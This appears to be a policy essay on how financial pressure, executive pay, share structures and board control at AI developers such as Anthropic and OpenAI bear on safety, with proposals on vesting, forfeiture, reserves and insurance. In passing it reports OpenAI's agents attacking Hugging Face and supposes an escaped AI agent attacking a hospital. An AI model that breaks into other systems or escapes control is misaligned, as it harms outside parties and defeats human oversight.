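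*Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's investor, lender, cloud provider, marketplace, customer and competitor. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110bn on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100bn at the listing price. If Anthropic's growth stopped, Amazon could have both unused data centres and a stake worth much less. Amazon and the other large cloud companies could probably absorb such losses better than a specialist data-centre company with one main tenant and a lot of debt.

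The loss could also fall on people who never chose to take the risk. Data centres need new power lines and sometimes new power stations. If a utility builds these for a data centre that never uses the power, other customers may have to pay for them through their bills. In June 2026 the American energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, but according to IBTimes UK it is still working out how to handle capacity it leases in existing data centres.

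The wider public would suffer if a crash caused a recession, or if a government rescued a company it considered too important to fail. A rescue would be more likely if many developers had ordered too much computing power at the same time, as with the banks in Farhi and Tirole's model. There is no clear evidence that developers are counting on a rescue.

Most of the people who would lose money have therefore agreed to the risk and can charge for it. A lender can ask for a higher interest rate, and a chip supplier can demand payment in advance. This makes a fall in demand different from an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim had no say. Over-ordering looks more like short-termism or honest error than risk-shifting. The exceptions are when electricity customers or taxpayers bear the cost, or when lenders misjudge how much depends on a single forecast.

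### How a shortage of money might affect safety

OpenAI and Anthropic still have large reserves, so any prediction of what they would do about safety work if money ran short is conjecture. One danger is that safety research uses the same chips as everything else. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic shares one pool of computing power across all its work, and that at least two thirds of it goes to training, research and internal use. A company that badly needed revenue could move some of that capacity to paying customers, and safety experiments would be easy to postpone because no customer would notice.

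Delays would also become more expensive. Grandhi notes that models released in the previous six months produced more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue between July and September. A developer that depends so heavily on new models cannot hold one back for long without losing business, and it must still pay its bills. Anthropic's commitments for the next year average about $5.9bn a month. Managers who are short of money might therefore accept a risk they would have refused a year earlier, much as New Century moved into riskier mortgages after its loan portfolio was damaged.

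The pressure from rising payments for computing power might come just as Anthropic has to follow additional safety rules. According to Rijo, Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" reach the point at which, under its safety policy, AI counts as dramatically accelerating progress. Reaching that point would trigger the additional rules.

A shortage of money could also make AI development safer. Large training runs are among a developer's biggest costs, so a developer might cut those first, which would give safety researchers more time to study existing models. Cheaper computing power would help academics and non-profits too. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and the answer could differ between a developer that cuts its spending early and one that tries to recover by growing.

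On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He said the money it had raised would make this easier, which is reasonable because a company with ample cash can better withstand a delay. But the promise is untested, and in February the company had dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

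In August, Anthropic gave up some revenue by cutting off customers who were breaking its policies. It estimates that they produced 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September, or roughly $1.7bn to $2.3bn. Anthropic was not short of money at the time, and a company struggling to pay for its data centres would have found the decision much harder.

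## Pay, ownership and boards at AI developers

A developer that badly needed revenue would still have to choose whether to release a risky model or hold it back. The people making that choice usually have their own money at stake, and at some companies others can overrule them.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff stand to gain

The best account of pay at an AI developer comes from Anthropic's prospectus. Dario Amodei received $17.96m in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026), of which $654,167 was salary. About $13.3m came in share options and restricted stock units (shares the recipient gets later if certain conditions are met). The rest was mostly security costs and proceeds from a share buyback in June 2025.

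Amodei's annual pay is tiny compared with the value of the shares he already owns. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds between 241 and 245 million shares, including some options, and together these are worth about $200bn, according to Gerut (2026) in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. When trading opened in November at $111.50, each founder's holding was worth about $27bn. At that price, a 1% rise is worth about $270m to each founder, 15 times what Amodei earned in 2025. For the median bank chief executive in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's study, a 1% rise in the bank's share price was worth $468,000. There is little reason to expect large stakes to make Anthropic's founders careful if they did not make bankers careful.

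Ordinary staff have to wait longer for their money. Most of their stock units vest, or become fully theirs, over four years. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that the units also carried a "performance" condition, that Anthropic's share registration took effect. This condition was unrelated to how safe or successful the company's products were. If the listing had fallen through, even an employee with four years' service would have received nothing from these units. Staff therefore had good reason, in the months before November, both to avoid a serious incident and to keep quiet if one happened.

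Some insiders sold shares before the listing. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged a sale at $25.90 a share, and Krishna Rao, the finance chief, was among the sellers, according to another *Anthropic IPO* article in Financial Express. The sellers received less than a quarter of the price at which the shares opened seven months later. As with the bank executives, an early sale is weak evidence that the seller expected trouble. Rao also kept most of a 2024 option grant, which lets him buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each. Options with an exercise price so far below the market price behave almost exactly like shares, so they add little of the incentive to seek volatility that worried critics of bankers' pay.

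Anthropic told investors that it pays executives mostly in shares to retain them and to align their incentives with long-term shareholder value (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*). The European expert group recommended a similar approach for banks in 2009.

### Pay at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft

OpenAI filed its listing papers confidentially, so no comparable account of its executives' pay is public yet. Its current and former employees have already been able to sell shares, though, and in October 2025 they sold about $6.6bn worth at a price that valued the company at $500bn. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and he received none when the company reorganised in 2025. If that has not changed, he is unusual among chief executives in pushing for growth without a direct stake in the company, which shows that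 pay is not the only motive.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a share award in December 2022, more than half of which depended on how Alphabet's shareholder returns over two or three years compared with those of other large companies. Silicon Valley Bank used a similar measure for half of its executives' long-term awards. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, takes a salary of $1, and almost all his financial gains come from his shares. Meta's usual share awards to staff vest every quarter over four years, so employees can sell some shares every three months.

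Microsoft ties part of its senior executives' pay to preventing harm. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems, and a government review board blamed a series of avoidable mistakes by the company. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June 2024 that one third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's bonus would depend on cybersecurity. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that year, and it paid him $5.2m instead of about $10.7m.

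The $5.5m Nadella gave up was only about 7% of his total pay. That total still rose by 63% to $79.1m, because most of it came in shares and the share price had done well. A board that wanted security to matter as much as growth would have to apply the security test to the share awards too. The scheme also relies on the board's judgement of whether security has improved, which is harder to measure than revenue.

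### Who can stop a release

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the business alongside shareholders' profits. This gives a board legal protection if it delays a model at shareholders' expense. The public gets much less protection than it might seem, because under Delaware law only shareholders with more than a certain stake can sue to enforce the balance. If an escaped AI agent attacked a hospital, the hospital could sue for damages, but not on the grounds that the directors had ignored its interests.

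At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and its special share pays them nothing. Financial Express reports that Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, receives a fixed annual fee. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly block a model or dismiss the chief executive. It would have to persuade the directors it has chosen, or replace them, which may take too long to stop an imminent release.

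Anthropic's founders jointly own a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and each founder who stays has one vote on how to use it (Financial Express). The company has five classes of share, and the public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

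Employees might well do so. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless it brought him back. He returned within five days. Many of the staff were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86bn, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. They may also have been loyal to Altman or thought that the board had behaved badly, so the letter does not prove that they acted for money. But the episode shows that employees can get a board to reverse a decision it had full legal authority to make.

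Anthropic's directors have more financial interest in the company than its trustees do. From 2027 each outside director will receive $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in shares a year. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust nominated Narasimhan. A company he and his wife own had paid about $10m for shares that were worth nearly $19m at the opening price. This financial interest is probably not enough to decide how a man in his position votes, but it would have been easy to avoid.

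The safety and security committee of OpenAI's non-profit foundation can require changes to a model or halt its release, under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation also kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation. On safety questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. One weakness is that nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board when the new structure began. Another is that the foundation's charitable budget depends on OpenAI's growth, because it received about 26% of the corporation, a stake then worth about $130bn.

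Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of the shares. The other directors can advise him against releasing a model, but he can replace them. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026.

Founder control probably reduces short-termism because it removes the threat of a takeover, one of the pressures in Stein's model. Anthropic will also have staggered elections for its directors once most of the founders have left, and it has used an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that nominates directors. A governance rating service would mark the company down for both, but banks with low governance ratings did better in 2007–2009.

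That comparison is not very reassuring. Outside shareholders have little power at these companies, but the founders who do have power are among the largest shareholders. They have as much reason as any other owner to take a risk that raises the share price while leaving part of the harm to people outside the company. Whether they do so depends more on their character than on the company's structure, which is not the case where an outsider holds a veto.

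### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, makes clear. Each company promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, and stop them from breaking into other systems;
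- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Under the White House AI accord, the board committee is to "ensure any issues identified are remediated", but the clauses do not mention a power to stop a release (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor and sets no common method of testing (Business Standard's *US AI accord*).

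The most promising part of the accord is its reporting line, which sends both internal and external findings to directors. Aebi and his co-authors linked a similar arrangement to better results at banks. The directors' independence offers less protection. Banks with more independent directors did no better for their shareholders, and even Meta's independent directors are elected by Zuckerberg's votes.

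On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The dates make it easier to see which companies have kept the promise, though the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

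Compulsory rules may follow. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The group will reportedly consider whether developers should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Such a duty would also matter for pay, because nobody can cancel a bonus over an incident the company never disclosed.

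### What longer vesting would change

The banks' experience with deferral suggests making AI staff wait longer before they can sell their shares. In an example with invented figures, a release would add $10bn to the value of a developer's shares, but it also carries a 2% chance in each of the next five years of causing an incident that would cost shareholders $100bn and outsiders $300bn. Investors do not know about the risk. An employee owns 0.01% of the shares.

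| | Gain from the release | Expected loss from an incident | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who can sell after one year | $1m | $0.2m | +$0.8m |
| Employee who must hold for five years | $1m | $0.96m | +$0.04m |
| All shareholders, over five years | $10bn | $9.6bn | +$0.4bn |
| Outsiders, over five years | $0 | $28.8bn | −$28.8bn |

The longer wait removes nearly all of the employee's gain, so it works well against short-termism. But it only aligns the employee's interests with those of the shareholders, who still want the release. Holding the shares for even longer would not help, because the risk in the example ends after five years and the share price never reflects the $300bn.

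Long-dated shares could make things worse if the company used them to replace salary. An employee on a fixed salary gains nothing from this release and has no reason to support it. Five-year shares would give the same employee a small reason to support it, and a larger one if the possible loss to shareholders were smaller. Becht and colleagues made this argument about bankers.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

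Some people in AI safety therefore want to start by changing the pay of the few employees who assess whether a model is safe to release. Most AI companies pay these employees partly in shares, as they do other staff. If an evaluator holds $2m of shares and rightly recommends a delay that lowers the share price by 5%, the evaluator loses $100,000. An evaluator paid entirely in cash would lose nothing.

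This addresses both short-termism and risk-shifting, because the evaluator no longer shares in the gain from either. It may also reduce honest errors a little, since someone who gains nothing from a release has less reason to avoid looking for problems. Unlike the other proposals, it does not require anyone to decide afterwards whether an incident was serious enough or who caused it.

The main objection is that other people may take a warning more seriously if it costs the person who gives it money. Colleagues might also see an evaluator who is paid on different terms as an outsider and ignore the advice. These concerns have some merit, but they are a poor reason to make people lose money for giving honest warnings. If a company's managers respond only to warnings that cost somebody $100,000, that is a more serious problem than its pay scheme.

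In practice, though, the evaluator only advises, while managers with far larger holdings make the decision and can dismiss the evaluator or decline to promote them. The cash would also have to be generous. Keys and his co-authors linked well-paid risk officers to more careful lending, so giving up shares for a modest salary might remove an evaluator's conflict of interest but also reduce their influence. The cost should be manageable because few employees do this work. Anthropic already accepts the principle for its outside evaluators.

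### Forfeiting pay after an incident

Another way to change staff's financial incentives is to cancel part of their unvested shares if the company causes serious harm. This does little at a failed bank, where the shares have already lost most of their value, but an AI developer may hurt many people and remain extremely valuable. OpenAI was still raising money at a valuation of more than $1 trillion after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

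Forfeiture can therefore deal with risk-shifting at an AI developer, which it could not do at a failed bank. In the example, the incident costs everyone $400bn, and 0.01% of that is $40m. The employee would lose $10m through the share price anyway, so the rule would have to cancel another $30m of shares. The expected result for the employee who must hold for five years then falls from a gain of $40,000 to a loss of about $2.8m, and the release is no longer attractive. Forfeiture only works if the shares are still unvested when the harm occurs, so it needs long vesting periods.

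Somebody has to decide what counts as a serious incident. A board would be judging its own company and perhaps its own conduct. A regulator or court would be more independent but slower, so the shares might vest before it decided. The accord's external auditors could establish the facts, but each company hires its own auditors. Automatic triggers, which Logue and colleagues suggest for bankers, would be easier to apply to a death or a break-in than to a slow harm such as dependence on a chatbot.

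The strongest reason for caution about forfeiture is that it would reward staff for keeping quiet about incidents. Staff who stood to lose $30m if an incident became public would have a strong incentive to call it a minor technical fault. The rule could protect people who reported a problem early, but many employees would still lose money when a colleague reported one. Forfeiture would also punish honest errors unless someone examined what staff knew before the incident.

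Existing contracts may also work against it. Anthropic's severance agreements from October 2026 let some executives' shares vest sooner if they leave in specified circumstances. Unless these terms exclude dismissal over safety, an executive dismissed for that reason could still keep the shares.

### Capital and compulsory insurance

The remaining proposals would make the company bear more of the harm without changing pay. One, based on bank regulation, would require developers to set money aside in proportion to the danger of their models. A developer could reduce the requirement by making its models easier to check. Using Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue, annualised, a reserve of 10% of annual revenue would be $6.8bn, and a reserve of 30% would be about $20bn.

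A reserve addresses risk-shifting because the owners have more to lose before losses fall on others. It could also compensate the victims of an honest error. But while a bank's shareholders lose money automatically when its loans go bad, a developer's reserve covers harm to outsiders only if a court or a law makes the developer pay. A reserve requirement would therefore achieve little without clear liability.

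It would also require a regulator to estimate the danger in advance. Bank regulators have decades of data on defaults, yet they required very little capital against the AAA securities on which UBS lost more than $20bn. No comparable data exist for AI models. A poor formula could even favour the wrong models, as developers learned which dangers it missed.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, prefers to have insurers price the danger. His employer could profit from this policy, although it did not fund the paper. He accepts that insurance normally makes people less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. But he claims that an insurer can more than make up for this if it inspects its customers, charges the careless ones more, refuses to cover the worst and pays for safety research.

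Whether insurance encourages safety work depends on how the premium is set, as the earlier example of a delayed model shows. The delay for safety work cost the developer $500m and saved it only $200m, because it would pay only a fifth of the harm from an incident. If the law made it liable for the full $100bn and required it to insure the whole amount, an insurer that recognised the safety work would lower the premium by $1bn, and the developer would choose to delay. An insurer that charged every developer the same premium would give it no reason to spend anything on safety, which is worse than having no insurance.

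Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement to buy ordinary cover. He would require cover only for catastrophes that insurance policies usually exclude, and would prefer a single specialist insurer for the few largest developers. Ideally, this would be a mutual, owned by its customers, so that each developer would help pay for its rivals' accidents and have a reason to inspect those rivals. He would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since it would then only be insuring itself.

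Insurance mainly addresses risk-shifting. It could also correct honest errors, because an outside insurer need not share the founders' optimism, which Trout considers common in young industries. The insurer would judge claims first, and the courts would settle disputes. Trout thinks insurance works best with a no-fault rule, under which victims must prove that the developer's system harmed them but not that the developer was careless.

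Pricing is the hardest problem. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes undercharged to win customers and encouraged them to complete checklists instead of reducing risk. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but it would also have no other insurer's estimates to compare with its own. Nobody has enough experience to know whether the chance of a catastrophe is 2% or 3%. Like Rajan's fund manager, the insurer would collect premiums in nearly every year and face ruin in a rare one, so its managers would need to be paid for something other than the current year's profit. If a disaster were large enough to bankrupt the insurer, the public would still pay the rest.
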